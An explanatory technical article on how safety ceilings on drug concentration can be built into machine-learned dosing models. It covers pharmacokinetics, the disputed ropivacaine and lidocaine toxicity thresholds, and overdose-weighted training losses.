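# Safety limits on drug concentration in machine-learned dosing models

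## How dosing models work and where a limit can enter

A dosing model uses facts about a patient to calculate a recommended dose of a drug, or to make a prediction that helps someone choose the dose. These models matter most for drugs whose effective concentration is close to their harmful one. Too much vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections, can injure the kidneys, and too little fails to treat the infection. Tacrolimus, which keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted kidney, and the anaesthetic propofol also need careful dosing.

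Traditional dosing models consist of equations that pharmacologists wrote down and then fitted to blood samples. In a learned dosing model, machine learning supplies the dose, or supplies the prediction behind it. Nothing in the learning process makes such a model respect a safety ceiling, meaning the concentration or exposure that a dose should not exceed. A developer has to put the ceiling in somewhere, and the possible places depend on how the model works. (For several drugs the right ceiling is itself in dispute, but the mechanics are the same wherever it lies.)

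### From dose to concentration

The simplest pharmacokinetic model, the one-compartment model, treats the body as a single well-stirred tank. A dose D, injected quickly into a vein, mixes at once into a volume V, and the body then removes the drug at a rate proportional to the amount still present. The plasma concentration, the amount of drug per volume of blood plasma, follows

C(t) = (D/V)·exp(−kt).

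V, the volume of distribution, is the ratio of the amount of drug in the body to its concentration in plasma. For a drug that moves readily into fat or muscle, V can be larger than the volume of the body. The constant k equals CL/V, where CL is the clearance, the volume of plasma that the body clears of drug each hour. The half-life, the time in which the concentration halves, is 0.693/k, or 0.693·V/CL.

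Suppose a patient receives a 1,000 mg injection of an invented drug with V = 50 L and CL = 5 L/h. The concentration peaks at the start, at 1,000/50 = 20 mg/L. With k = 0.1 per hour, the half-life is 6.9 hours, and 6.0 mg/L remains after 12 hours. The area under the concentration curve (AUC), a measure of total exposure, is D/CL = 200 mg·h/L. For a given dose, the AUC depends on clearance but not on volume.

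Patients rarely get only one dose. If a nurse repeats the injection every 12 hours, each dose adds to what remains of the earlier ones, and the peaks rise until the body removes as much between doses as each dose adds. This steady state arrives after about four to five half-lives, according to *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs* (2025), an entry in the medical reference StatPearls. The peak is then (D/V)/(1 − exp(−kτ)), where τ is the interval between doses. The trough, the lowest point just before the next dose, is that peak times exp(−kτ). The table compares the patient above with one who has half the clearance but is otherwise identical.

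| 1,000 mg every 12 hours | Clearance 5 L/h | Clearance 2.5 L/h |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 6.9 h | 13.9 h |
| Peak after the first dose | 20 mg/L | 20 mg/L |
| Peak at steady state | 28.6 mg/L | 44.3 mg/L |
| Trough at steady state | 8.6 mg/L | 24.3 mg/L |
| AUC over 24 hours at steady state | 400 mg·h/L | 800 mg·h/L |

Suppose the ceiling is 40 mg/L. The first peak is the same in both patients and well below the ceiling. In the slower patient, the next three peaks are 31, 37 and 40.3 mg/L, so the fourth dose, a day and a half into treatment, pushes the concentration over the limit. A check on the first dose alone would miss this.

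It also matters which quantity the ceiling limits. Giving the first patient 500 mg every 6 hours leaves the daily AUC at 400 mg·h/L, but the peak falls from 28.6 to 22.2 mg/L and the trough rises from 8.6 to 12.2 mg/L. Smaller, more frequent doses therefore make it easier to stay under a ceiling on peaks, harder to stay under one on troughs, and no easier or harder to stay under one on AUC.

### Why patients given the same dose differ

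According to guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, the concentration a dose produces regularly varies with body weight, how well the organs that break down and excrete drugs are working, and other medicines taken at the same time. Age also affects it. StatPearls cautions that the textbook half-life assumes a single compartment, healthy kidneys and liver, and no interacting drugs, and that clinicians rarely see all of these conditions together.

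A population pharmacokinetic model describes these differences statistically. It has a typical value for each parameter, adjusts that value for known characteristics such as weight or kidney function, and adds random variation for the rest. The usual form for patient i is

CLᵢ = CL_typical · exp(ηᵢ),

where ηᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. The exponential keeps clearance positive, and ω is roughly the coefficient of variation, so ω = 0.3 means that clearance varies by about 30% around its typical value. *Comparison of the pharmacokinetic variations of different concentrations of ropivacaine*, a study of a local anaesthetic in chest surgery, used this form and added a residual error to cover the gap that remains between each measured concentration and the model's prediction for that patient.

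A researcher can create virtual patients by drawing many values of η, then count how many exceed the ceiling under a given regimen. That share is the exceedance probability. In the invented example, the steady-state peak reaches the 40 mg/L ceiling when the half-life equals the 12-hour interval, which happens at a clearance of 2.9 L/h. With ω = 0.3 and the volume held fixed, about 3% of patients have a lower clearance than that. Raising the dose by a fifth, to 1,200 mg, increases the share from 3% to 18%, although the typical patient's peak is still only 34 mg/L, so a regimen that keeps the typical patient below the ceiling can still be unsafe for others.

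Blood samples narrow the uncertainty for a particular person. The standard technique, maximum a posteriori Bayesian estimation, looks for the parameter values that best explain the patient's measured concentrations while paying a price for straying from the population. In its simplest form it minimises

Σ (measured − predicted)²/σ² + Σ η²/ω²,

with σ the size of the residual error. With one or two samples the population dominates the answer, and with more samples the patient's own data take over.

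Patient characteristics do not explain much of the variation in propofol concentration. *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models* (Absalom and Schnider, 2025) describes an experiment in which healthy volunteers aged 25 to 81 received the drug twice, a week apart. A model that ignored the volunteers' characteristics had an error of 24%, and a model that adjusted for them still had an error of 17.4%. The same volunteer also differed between the two occasions about as much as one volunteer differed from another. Some of this variation can arise within a single operation, because an anxious patient's heart pumps hard before anaesthesia and slows after it, which changes how the body handles propofol. Neither a traditional nor a machine-learned model can predict the concentration exactly, however many inputs it uses.

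### Target-controlled infusion and the effect site

Anaesthetists already use pharmacokinetic models at the bedside through target-controlled infusion (TCI). The clinician sets a target concentration, and a pump calculates the infusion rate that should reach and hold it. Researchers described the technique in the 1980s, regulators first approved pumps for propofol in 1996, and clinicians now use it for millions of patients a year, according to the 2018 review *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*.

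The pump's model typically has three compartments: the blood, tissues with a rich blood supply, and tissues with a poor one, such as fat. At a constant infusion rate, the concentration would rise slowly as the tissues filled, so the pump gives a quick loading dose and then keeps reducing the rate. The pump calculates the concentration it displays without measuring the drug, and the true concentration can be noticeably higher or lower.

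Propofol acts in the brain, and the brain lags behind the blood. Pharmacologists represent the lag with an effect site, a notional compartment whose concentration Ce follows the plasma concentration Cp according to

dCe/dt = ke0·(Cp − Ce).

A larger ke0 means a shorter lag. *High initial target blood concentration in target‐controlled infusion* illustrates the lag with one widely used model and a plasma target of 3.0 µg/mL. The calculated blood concentration reaches the target in about 15 seconds, while the calculated brain concentration takes 15 minutes. To shorten the wait, clinicians can target the effect site instead. The pump then temporarily raises the plasma concentration above the target so that the brain concentration rises faster, and ke0 largely determines the size of the first dose. A ceiling on plasma concentration can therefore conflict with an effect-site target in the first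 few minutes.

Patients differ in their sensitivity to a drug, so even knowing the concentration exactly would not be enough to determine the dose. The bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100 computed from brain waves, indicates the depth of anaesthesia, and the usual target is 40 to 60. *Propofol*, a 2025 review of the drug in children's anaesthesia, gives 1.8–3.5 mg/L as the corresponding concentration range. In a study that Absalom and Schnider cite, patients needed target concentrations from 2 to 6 mg/L for adequate anaesthesia. Some learned models for anaesthesia therefore use the BIS rather than concentration to guide dosing, which affects where a concentration limit can enter.

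### Models that predict, and a search that picks the dose

*Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* (Ribba, 2023) describes the traditional way to individualise a dose: estimate the patient's parameters from the available measurements, then simulate several feasible regimens and pick the best. Machine learning can make the predictions while the search for the best regimen stays the same. One system reviewed in *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this for vancomycin in newborns. An ensemble of decision trees predicts the steady-state trough from creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), age, weight and the dosing regimen, and then the system predicts the AUC from that trough. In a trial on virtual patients, the resulting doses brought 80.3% of them to the intended exposure, far more than standard dosing did.

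The search can enforce a ceiling by rejecting any dose whose predicted concentration is too high. This works only if the predictions hold for doses the patient has not yet received, and a model can be accurate at the current dose without having learned how changing the dose affects concentration. *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing* (Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated transplant patients taking tacrolimus. Each model received three blood samples at one dose and had to predict the AUC at that dose and at another. An earlier neural network, trained as its designers had proposed, had a median error of 11.9% at the current dose and 60.4% at the alternative. Its response to dose was about a quarter as strong as it should have been. The blood samples already indicate the patient's exposure, so a network can fit every visit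 in its training data while making very little use of the dose.

This error can make a safety ceiling ineffective. A search that uses such a model to raise a low exposure will keep increasing the dose because the predicted exposure hardly changes, and the ceiling check will approve the result because it relies on the same prediction. Training on hospital records can make the error worse. Clinicians give lower doses to patients who clear the drug slowly, so a model may learn this prescribing habit instead of the drug's effect.

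The most effective remedy was to train on pairs of visits by the same patient at two different doses. With that change, and with patient characteristics added, the earlier network's error at the new dose fell to 15.9%, and a network that Maurel and colleagues designed for the purpose reached 13.2%. Traditional equations can also fail at a new dose. In the simulation, elimination was saturable, meaning that the body's capacity to remove the drug ran short at high concentrations, so exposure rose faster than the dose. Bayesian estimation with a model that wrongly assumed proportional elimination had an error of 8.7% at the current dose and 29.5% at the new one. With the right equations, the error at the new dose was 9.9%, lower than that of the learned models. Accuracy at the current dose was a poor guide to which approach would fail at the new one.

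### Models that output the dose

A network can also skip the search and return the regimen itself. Fauvel, Pavone and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space*, trained one for levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease. Its inputs are a patient's pharmacokinetic parameters and sensitivity to the drug, and its outputs are the sizes and times of up to seven doses a day. For training they drew 20,000 virtual patients from a population model, simulated the concentration that the network's regimen would produce in each, and adjusted the network to reduce

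(1/T) ∫ (Ce(s) − C*)² ds,

the average squared distance over the treatment period T between the effect-site concentration and the patient's target C*. The trained network's regimens were nearly indistinguishable from those of a full optimisation for each patient, at a fraction of the computing cost.

That formula sets no upper limit on concentration. It penalizes an overshoot of 1 mg/L exactly as much as an undershoot of 1 mg/L, whatever the clinical consequences of each. A separate constraint keeps each dose between 0 and 250 mg, but it does not limit concentration directly, and the same 250 mg produces very different concentrations in different people.

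Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a smaller network by imitation. They simulated 50 patients on vancomycin for 24 days under a rule-based dosing scheme and fitted the network to reproduce the scheme's dose from the current drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. A network trained this way reproduces any caution built into the original rules, to within its fitting error. Because they built the network to demonstrate a proof about its maximum output, they did not evaluate how well it doses.

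A network that skips the search outputs a dose but no predicted concentration. Anyone who wants to check the dose against a ceiling has to run a pharmacokinetic model afterwards or build the ceiling into the network's training.

### Controllers that adjust an infusion

In anaesthesia and intensive care, dosing is a series of small decisions, each depending on how the patient responded to the last. Developers often train controllers for such tasks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The controller observes the patient's state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and learns which actions produce the most reward over the whole course of treatment. In the propofol example that Ribba describes, the controller chose every 5 seconds whether to give a dose. Two minutes of treatment involves 24 such decisions and 2²⁴ possible schedules, more than 16 million, which is too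 many to simulate one by one. The controller was trained on a simulated patient, and the reward was higher the closer the BIS came to its target.

This objective also leaves out concentration. The reward discourages overdoses only to the extent that they push the BIS too low, so a developer who wants a concentration ceiling must add it to the reward or enforce it separately.

Some controllers work with the pump's own model instead of replacing it. Absalom and Schnider describe one that chooses the effect-site target for a conventional TCI system, which then calculates the infusion rate. In simulation, this controller outperformed a standard feedback algorithm. Controllers can also work slowly. Gong and colleagues list a reinforcement-learning agent that sets both the dose of infliximab, an antibody treatment, and the interval between infusions for children with Crohn's disease. Controllers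 overlap with models that output a dose. The vancomycin network of Sirman and colleagues learned by imitation, but it would act as a controller in use because it would run every 12 hours on the latest concentration.

### Soft and hard limits

A soft limit is one that the model may exceed at a cost. A developer might train a network to minimise

(C − C*)² + λ·max(0, C − C_max)²,

where C_max is the ceiling and λ the penalty weight, the number that sets how much an overdose costs relative to a missed target. The second term is zero below the ceiling and grows above it. Since training minimises the average over all patients, a few overdoses remain acceptable if avoiding them would leave many other patients short of the target. Raising λ shifts the balance towards caution, but no finite λ guarantees that every patient stays below C_max.

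A hard limit is one that the method does not allow the model to exceed, given its assumptions. For a rapid injection into a patient whose concentration is already c, the rule is short:

D ≤ V·(C_max − c).

The slower patient in the table has 24.3 mg/L in the blood just before the next dose. With a ceiling of 40 mg/L and an assumed volume of 50 L, the rule limits that dose to about 785 mg instead of the usual 1,000 mg. But if the patient's true volume is 40 L, 785 mg raises the concentration by 19.6 mg/L to 43.9 mg/L, which is over the ceiling even though the dose followed the rule.

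Any claim of a hard limit therefore depends heavily on its assumptions. In a population model, for example, clearance can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the steady-state peak grows without bound as clearance approaches zero, so no fixed repeated dose keeps every possible patient under the ceiling. A guarantee has to restrict the range of patients it covers, use a measurement from the patient being dosed, or limit something simpler than concentration, as the 250 mg maximum for levodopa does.

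A ceiling can act at six points. Developers can add a penalty for overdoses to the training loss, or to the reward from which a controller learns; both normally give soft limits. They can leave the predictive model unchanged and apply the ceiling when choosing among candidate regimens, for instance by rejecting every regimen that is too likely to exceed it before comparing the rest. They can cap or correct the dose after the model has produced it. They can prove mathematically, before the model is used, that no input within a stated range leads to a dose above the limit. During treatment, clinicians can monitor the concentration or the drug's effect and reduce or stop the drug.

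## What the concentration ceilings rest on

All of these methods need a number for the ceiling, which often comes from a few small experiments. Ropivacaine, a long-acting local anaesthetic, is a useful example because researchers have measured it in many patients and still disagree about the concentration at which it becomes toxic. Anaesthetists inject it around nerves or between layers of muscle to block pain, and it gradually enters the blood. Too high a concentration disturbs the brain, causing numbness around the mouth, ringing in the ears, twitching and eventually seizures, and can stop the heart. Papers usually put the toxic threshold at either 2.2 or 3.4 µg/mL (the same as mg/L), and Butiulca, Farczadi and colleagues (2025), in *LC-MS/MS assisted pharmacokinetic and tissue distribution study of ropivacaine*, call the value controversial.

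### Where 2.2 and 3.4 µg/mL come from

To find a toxic concentration, researchers infuse the drug into healthy volunteers until symptoms appear, then measure its concentration in their blood. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for ropivacaine describes two such studies, with 24 volunteers in total. The researchers infused 10 mg a minute until the volunteers noticed effects such as tingling, numbness around the mouth or disturbed vision or hearing. The volunteers tolerated an average of 124 mg in one study and 115 mg in the other. Pfizer reports that the highest arterial concentration volunteers tolerated averaged 4.3 µg/mL, with a range from 3.4 to 5.3.

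The figure of 3.4 is the bottom of that range. *Physiology-Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling of Ropivacaine After External Oblique Intercostal Plane Block* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an experiment that Knudsen's group published in 1997. The figure of 2.2 comes from the same experiment, as cited in *A prospective observational study of plasma concentrations and safety* (Trocheris-Fumery, Pruvot and colleagues, 2026).

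Much of the gap comes from where the researchers drew the blood. During a fast infusion, arterial blood carries the drug to the tissues, and venous blood returns after the tissues have absorbed some of the drug. In Knudsen's volunteers, the arterial concentration was about twice the venous one, according to the case report *Ropivacaine Plasma Concentrations after 192-Hour High Dose Epidural Ropivacaine Infusion*, and 4.3 is likewise about twice 2.2.

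The two thresholds are also different statistics. *Altered Pharmacokinetics of Ropivacaine in Patients Undergoing Laparoscopic Major Hepatectomy* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives the lower one as 2.2 µg/mL with a standard deviation of 0.8, so it is an average. About half of the volunteers must have reached their limit at a lower venous concentration, and if the values followed a normal distribution, about one in six did so below 1.4 µg/mL. The higher threshold, 3.4 µg/mL, is the lowest arterial value among 12 volunteers. For a random sample of that size, on average one person in 13 from the wider population would fall below the lowest value observed. Some people would therefore have symptoms at either concentration. But the volunteers stopped at tingling or twitching, well short of a seizure, so a patient who exceeds the threshold is not necessarily in danger.

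The choice of ceiling greatly affects the dose. Tang and colleagues estimated from virtual patients that adults aged 45 or younger could receive up to 335 mg of ropivacaine while keeping the peak concentration below 3.4 µg/mL. Since concentration rises roughly in proportion to dose, a ceiling of 2.2 µg/mL would reduce that to about 217 mg.

### Patients on the wrong side of the threshold

Ordinary clinical doses produce concentrations close to these thresholds and sometimes above them. The table gives average peaks of total ropivacaine.

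| Procedure | Dose | Average peak (µg/mL) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidural infusion for 72 hours, three groups | about 1,200–2,100 mg | 2.3–2.8 | Pfizer |
| Block of the nerves to the arm | 300 mg | 2.3 | Pfizer |
| Abdominal wall block, gynaecological surgery | 3 mg/kg | 2.5 | Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| Abdominal wall block, Caesarean section | 2.5 mg/kg | 1.8 | Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier work |
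| Abdominal wall block, keyhole liver surgery | 3 mg/kg | 2.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Block between the muscles over the ribs, open liver surgery | 112.5 mg | 0.8 (median) | Tang and colleagues |

In three of the six rows the average peak was above 2.2 µg/mL, and individual patients went higher still. Zhang and colleagues studied ten patients who were having a large part of the liver, the organ that breaks ropivacaine down, removed. Three of them passed 2.2 µg/mL and one reached 3.83, yet the researchers saw no signs of toxicity. However, most of the patients were still emerging from general anaesthesia when their concentrations peaked. An unconscious patient cannot report a numb tongue, and *Pharmacokinetics of Local Anesthetics in Fascial Plane Blocks* (Zengin, Yörükoğlu and colleagues, 2026) warns that general anaesthesia can mask the early signs of toxicity in the brain.

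The open liver operations avoid most of that problem. In Tang and colleagues' study, anaesthetists gave the block about half an hour before general anaesthesia, and concentrations peaked after a median of 10 minutes, so patients were typically still awake at the peak. None of the 35 had symptoms, though the highest arterial concentration, 2.34 µg/mL, was above one published threshold and well below the other. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which 3 of 12 patients who had passed the lower threshold showed signs of toxicity.

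Toxicity also seems to occur below the threshold. *Lidocaine-Associated CNS Toxicity at Therapeutic Dosage*, a case report with a literature review, describes seizures in two patients with ropivacaine concentrations of 2.13 and 1.5 µg/mL, although a later brain-wave recording suggested that one of them had underlying epilepsy. Riff, Le Caloch and colleagues (2022), in *Local Anesthetic Plasma Concentrations as a Valuable Tool to Confirm the Diagnosis*, collected 33 suspected cases from hospitals in Marseille over ten years. Only three patients had a concentration above the toxic threshold, which the researchers set at 3 to 3.5 µg/mL for ropivacaine. Late sampling explains part of this, because in 63% of cases staff first drew blood ten minutes or more after symptoms began, and the concentration of a drug accidentally injected into a vein can fall a long way in that time. Some of the suspected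 cases may also have had another cause. These results are weak evidence for a lower threshold, but they show that a low measurement cannot rule out toxicity.

### Lidocaine and the speed of the rise

The thresholds for lidocaine, an older and shorter-acting local anaesthetic, rest on even less evidence. Textbooks associate concentrations above 5 µg/mL with neurological symptoms and those above 10 µg/mL with unstable circulation. *Intravenous lidocaine infusion as a component of multimodal analgesia for colorectal surgery* (Greenwood, Nimmo and colleagues, 2019) traces these figures largely to two experiments. In 1960 Foldes and colleagues gave rapid injections to 12 volunteers, two of whom had convulsions. A year later Bromage compared blood levels with symptoms in seven patients.

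Greenwood and colleagues checked whether their hospital's infusions stayed below those levels. Their 32 patients, who were having major bowel surgery in Edinburgh, received 1.5 mg/kg over 20 minutes and then 60 or 120 mg an hour, depending on body weight. Concentrations ranged from 0.6 to 12.3 µg/mL, and two patients went above 10. Nobody reported symptoms. Every patient was under general anaesthesia at the 30-minute sample, so the absence of symptoms then means little. But the average concentration rose from 2.8 µg/mL at that point to 4.9 at 12 hours, when the patients were awake and could have reported symptoms. Anaesthesia is therefore a much smaller problem for this result than for the liver surgery result. The hospital still changed its protocol and now calculates doses from ideal body weight.

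The speed of injection is a likely explanation, because a rapid injection sends a brief surge of drug to the brain before other tissues have absorbed their share, while a slow infusion does not. In *The use of intravenous lidocaine for postoperative pain and recovery*, a consensus statement that followed a patient's death, Foo, Macfarlane and colleagues note that early toxicity studies infused lidocaine 10 to 20 times faster than hospitals do now. They conclude that symptoms correlate with plasma concentration, but not reliably. *Effects of regional anesthesia techniques on local anesthetic plasma levels and complications*, a trial in neck artery surgery, likewise attributes ropivacaine's effects on the brain to how fast its concentration rises as well as to the peak.

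A ceiling on concentration alone does not distinguish a fast injection from a slow infusion that reaches the same peak. A dosing model that controls the infusion rate therefore needs a separate limit on that rate. Foo and colleagues set one by spreading the first dose over 10 minutes.

Lidocaine's half-life is about 100 minutes after a short infusion but averaged 3.2 hours after 24 hours in one study that Foo and colleagues cite, so a rate that was safe on the first day can be too high on the second. The breakdown products may also accumulate, and a model that predicts only lidocaine concentration would not account for them. Greenwood and colleagues mention a patient in another hospital who became disoriented and hallucinated on the fourth day, with a lidocaine concentration of only 6.5 µg/mL, and suggest that the breakdown products could have been responsible.

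### Total and unbound drug

About 94% of the ropivacaine in plasma is attached to proteins, mainly one called alpha-1 acid glycoprotein. Only the unbound remainder can leave the blood and act on the brain or heart. If fᵤ is the unbound fraction,

C_unbound = fᵤ · C_total.

If fᵤ is 6%, a total concentration of 2.2 µg/mL includes 0.13 µg/mL of unbound drug. In a patient with half as much binding protein, fᵤ might be 12%, and the same total would include 0.26 µg/mL. A ceiling on total concentration is therefore too lenient for people who bind less of the drug. According to Zengin and colleagues, these people include infants under six months, pregnant women and malnourished patients.

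After surgery, the error is usually in the opposite direction. The liver makes more of the binding protein in response to injury, so total ropivacaine can rise during a long epidural infusion while the unbound concentration changes much less. This helps explain how the groups in Pfizer's table could average more than 2.2 µg/mL.

In Zhang and colleagues' liver patients, the binding protein rose too late to lower the peak in unbound ropivacaine. That peak came 90 minutes after the injection, and the protein was at its lowest at two hours. By 24 hours the protein was at 1.5 times its starting level, and Zhang and colleagues credit this rise with protecting the patients, who had also started with somewhat more of the protein than healthy adults have. Total ropivacaine peaked at 45 minutes, so a single blood sample at that time would have missed the highest unbound concentration.

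The threshold for unbound concentration is disputed too. The published values are 0.15 µg/mL, which matches the venous average in Knudsen's experiment, and 0.6 µg/mL, which matches the arterial average. The highest unbound concentration among the liver patients was 0.17 µg/mL, just above the lower threshold and far below the higher one. In a chest wall block study that Zengin and colleagues cite, half of the 20 patients had unbound concentrations in the potentially toxic range. Unbound drug is also harder to measure than total drug, and most nerve block studies report only the total. A dosing model trained on such data can predict total concentration, but a developer would need further measurements or assumptions to estimate the unbound concentration from it.

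### Two local anaesthetics together

Lidocaine and ropivacaine act in the same way, and the US label for *ropivacaine injection* warns that similar anaesthetics may have additive effects. A model that checks each drug against its own ceiling can miss this. A simple correction is to add up the fractions of each threshold:

C_lidocaine/5 + C_ropivacaine/2.2 ≤ 1.

A patient with 4 µg/mL of lidocaine and 1.8 µg/mL of ropivacaine is below the threshold for each drug, but the two concentrations, each divided by its threshold, add up to 1.6, which exceeds the combined limit of 1. The formula is a cautious rule of thumb because it assumes that the drugs' effects add exactly and depends on two uncertain thresholds.

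Trocheris-Fumery and colleagues measured both drugs in 50 patients having major abdominal surgery. The patients received intravenous lidocaine until the end of the operation, and then ropivacaine through an epidural catheter. One patient passed the lidocaine threshold, at 5.2 µg/mL, and another passed the ropivacaine threshold, at 2.54 µg/mL. No patient showed signs of toxicity.

This is reassuring about giving one drug straight after the other, but it provides little evidence about high concentrations of both at once. Two hours after the switch, the median concentrations were 1.2 µg/mL for lidocaine and only 0.13 µg/mL for ropivacaine, giving a sum of 0.3. The patient who reached 5.2 µg/mL of lidocaine later had 2.04 µg/mL of ropivacaine. If those two values had coincided, her sum would have been almost 2. With no events among 50 patients, the true rate of toxicity could still be as high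 as about 6%. The researchers also did not measure unbound drug. They suggest that their results challenge the consensus statement by Foo and colleagues, which recommends a four-hour gap between a lidocaine infusion and an epidural bolus, but they call for larger controlled studies.

Reports of harm mostly involve drugs given at the same time. In 13 of the 33 suspected cases in Marseille, the patient had received both drugs. *Ropivacaine and lidocaine-induced central nervous system toxicity following brachial plexus block* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes two patients with kidney failure who lost consciousness after an injection of the mixture. Case reports cannot show how often such harm occurs, but they are a good reason for a dosing model to account for every local anaesthetic a patient has recently received.

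### Peak, trough or 24-hour exposure

For local anaesthetics, the peak concentration is the natural quantity to limit, because harm follows within minutes of a high concentration. Other drugs cause harm more slowly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a review of drugs with little room between effective and harmful exposure, that the choice of measure should depend on how exposure relates to benefit and harm. The same drug may need more than one measure. Clinicians commonly adjust tacrolimus doses by the trough concentration, but the FDA downgraded a generic version because it might produce a higher peak than the original.

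Vancomycin illustrates the difference between a trough and total exposure. US guidelines used to recommend a trough of 15–20 mg/L for serious infections, but in 2020 they replaced it with a 24-hour AUC of 400–600 mg·h/L, partly to reduce kidney injury. The trough was a convenient stand-in for the AUC, but the relation between them depends on the dosing schedule. For the invented patient with a volume of 50 L and a clearance of 5 L/h, reaching a trough of 15 mg/L takes 1,740 mg every 12 hours or 617 mg every 6 hours. The 24-hour AUC is 696 mg·h/L on the 12-hour schedule, which exceeds the ceiling of 600, and 493 mg·h/L on the 6-hour schedule, which does not.

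### Propofol has no agreed plasma ceiling

Propofol has no toxic plasma threshold comparable to those for local anaesthetics. Its main immediate dangers are low blood pressure and weak breathing, which develop gradually and at different concentrations in different people. The published ranges describe effective concentrations, and patients differ too much for any of them to serve as a ceiling. A cap of 3.5 mg/L, the top of the range quoted earlier for children, would leave patients who need 6 mg/L inadequately anaesthetised, while a cap of 6 mg/L would do little to protect someone who needs only 2 mg/L.

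Anaesthetists therefore limit the effects of propofol. They treat a BIS below 40 as a sign of too much anaesthetic, and reduce the dose or support the circulation if blood pressure falls too far. A learned controller needs both limits, for example a BIS of at least 40 and a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, because a patient with an ideal BIS can still have dangerously low blood pressure. A maximum concentration is still useful as a backstop. If a BIS electrode comes loose and the monitor wrongly indicates that the patient is waking, the maximum stops the controller from raising the dose indefinitely. But the developer has to choose this maximum, because the medical literature does not supply one.

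### What a ceiling has to specify

"Keep ropivacaine below 2.2" is too vague for a dosing model to follow. A usable ceiling specifies a quantity, a time window, a tolerated exceedance probability and a margin. For a limit on the peak, they fit together as

P( max C(t) > C_tox/m ) ≤ α, for t between 0 and T,

where C is the quantity, T the length of the window, α the tolerated probability, C_tox the published threshold and m the margin, a number of at least 1.

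The quantity a ceiling limits depends on the type of sample as well as the drug. The thresholds for total arterial and unbound venous ropivacaine differ more than twentyfold, so a model trained on one measurement cannot be checked against the threshold for the other. For two similar drugs, the quantity may be the sum of each drug's concentration as a fraction of its own threshold. For propofol, it may be a bispectral index (BIS) value or a blood pressure.

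The window must include the time of greatest risk. After a single nerve block in the liver patients, a two-hour window would have covered the average peaks of both total and unbound drug, but a 30-minute window would have missed both. For repeated doses or a long infusion, the window must extend to steady state.

The tolerated probability is a clinical judgement that depends on how bad the harm is and on the consequences of underdosing. It directly affects the dose. *Comparison of the pharmacokinetic variations of different concentrations of ropivacaine* reports simulations in which the share of patients above 3.4 µg/mL was 1.2% at 4 mg/kg, 5.3% at 5 mg/kg and 20.6% at 6 mg/kg. The developer also has to say which patients the probability refers to, because an overall rate of 2% could mean 20% among the tenth of patients with liver disease and none among the rest.

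The margin allows for errors in the prediction and in the threshold. Suppose a model's predictions are right on average but have a log-normal error of about 30%. For a 95% chance that the true concentration is below 2.2 µg/mL, the predicted concentration must be no higher than 2.2/exp(1.645 × 0.3), or 1.34 µg/mL, a margin of 1.64. If the developer has already included that error when simulating the exceedance probability, applying the full margin would count it twice and leave patients with less pain relief than they could safely have. The margin should then cover only what the simulation leaves out, such as a patient's unusual sensitivity to the drug.

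## Penalising overdoses in the training loss

Once a developer has set a maximum concentration, the earliest place to apply it is the training loss, the number that training reduces. Adding a penalty for overdoses often takes a single line of code. The result is a soft limit, which the model can still exceed. How much protection it gives depends on the penalty's shape and weight, and on how many overdoses the training data contain.

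### Squared error has no ceiling in it

Learned dosing models commonly minimise a squared error, which penalises an overshoot as much as an equal undershoot. The levodopa network of Fauvel and colleagues uses this kind of loss, as do the two networks that predict propofol doses in *Increased propofol consumption with later anesthesia start times in sedated gastrointestinal endoscopy*.

An error measure that treats overshooting and undershooting equally is most harmful when the target is close to the upper limit. Frasca, Gazzaniga and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and precision medicine*, trained eight kinds of model to choose doses of ceftaroline, an antibiotic, for children. They defined the best dose as the one that brought the predicted concentration closest to 10 mg/L, whether from above or below. But their therapeutic range was 1 to 10 mg/L, so even a slight overshoot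 put a child outside it. Their neural network had the smallest average error, 1.53 mg, but its doses kept only about half of the patients in range. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an average error of 4.21 mg and kept 94% in range.

One would expect half to exceed a ceiling if errors were scattered evenly around it. The random forest may have done better because it tended to choose lower doses, although Frasca and colleagues do not report this. The percentages are rough because the test set held only 12 dosing events, and some may have come from children who were also in the training set. Still, a model can be very accurate in milligrams and put many patients over the limit. The simplest remedy here would have been a lower target.

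### A heavier weight on overdoses

A developer can also keep the target and make overdoses cost more. Let B be the highest dose that keeps a particular patient at or below the ceiling. The model has to recommend a dose D without knowing B exactly. If each milligram of overdose costs w times as much as a milligram of underdose, the loss is

w·max(0, D − B) + max(0, B − D).

To find the best D, consider raising it by 1 mg. For every patient whose dose is already too high, the loss rises by w. For everyone else it falls by 1. If p is the share of patients with too high a dose, the average loss changes by w·p − (1 − p). At the minimum this change is zero, which gives

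p = 1/(1 + w).

Equal weights therefore leave half the patients above the ceiling, and w = 19 leaves 5%. A developer who tolerates a probability α of exceeding the ceiling can calculate the weight as (1 − α)/α, but no finite weight brings that probability to zero.

Statisticians call this the pinball loss and usually write it with a single number τ between 0 and 1. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) uses τ = 0.75, which penalises an underestimate three times as heavily as an overestimate. A dosing model needs to penalise overestimates more heavily, and w = 19 corresponds to τ = 0.05.

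This protection leads to more underdosing. Suppose a drug's 24-hour AUC should be between 400 and 600 mg·h/L, clearance averages about 5 L/h and varies by 30%, and the model has no information to tell patients apart. Everyone then gets the same daily dose. The table shows how the best dose changes with the weight on overdoses.

| Overdose weight w | Daily dose | AUC in the typical patient | Patients above 600 | Patients below 400 | Patients in range |
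|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 mg | 600 | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 3 | 2,450 mg | 490 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 9 | 2,040 mg | 408 | 10% | 47% | 43% |
| 19 | 1,830 mg | 366 | 5% | 62% | 33% |
| 99 | 1,490 mg | 299 | 1% | 84% | 15% |

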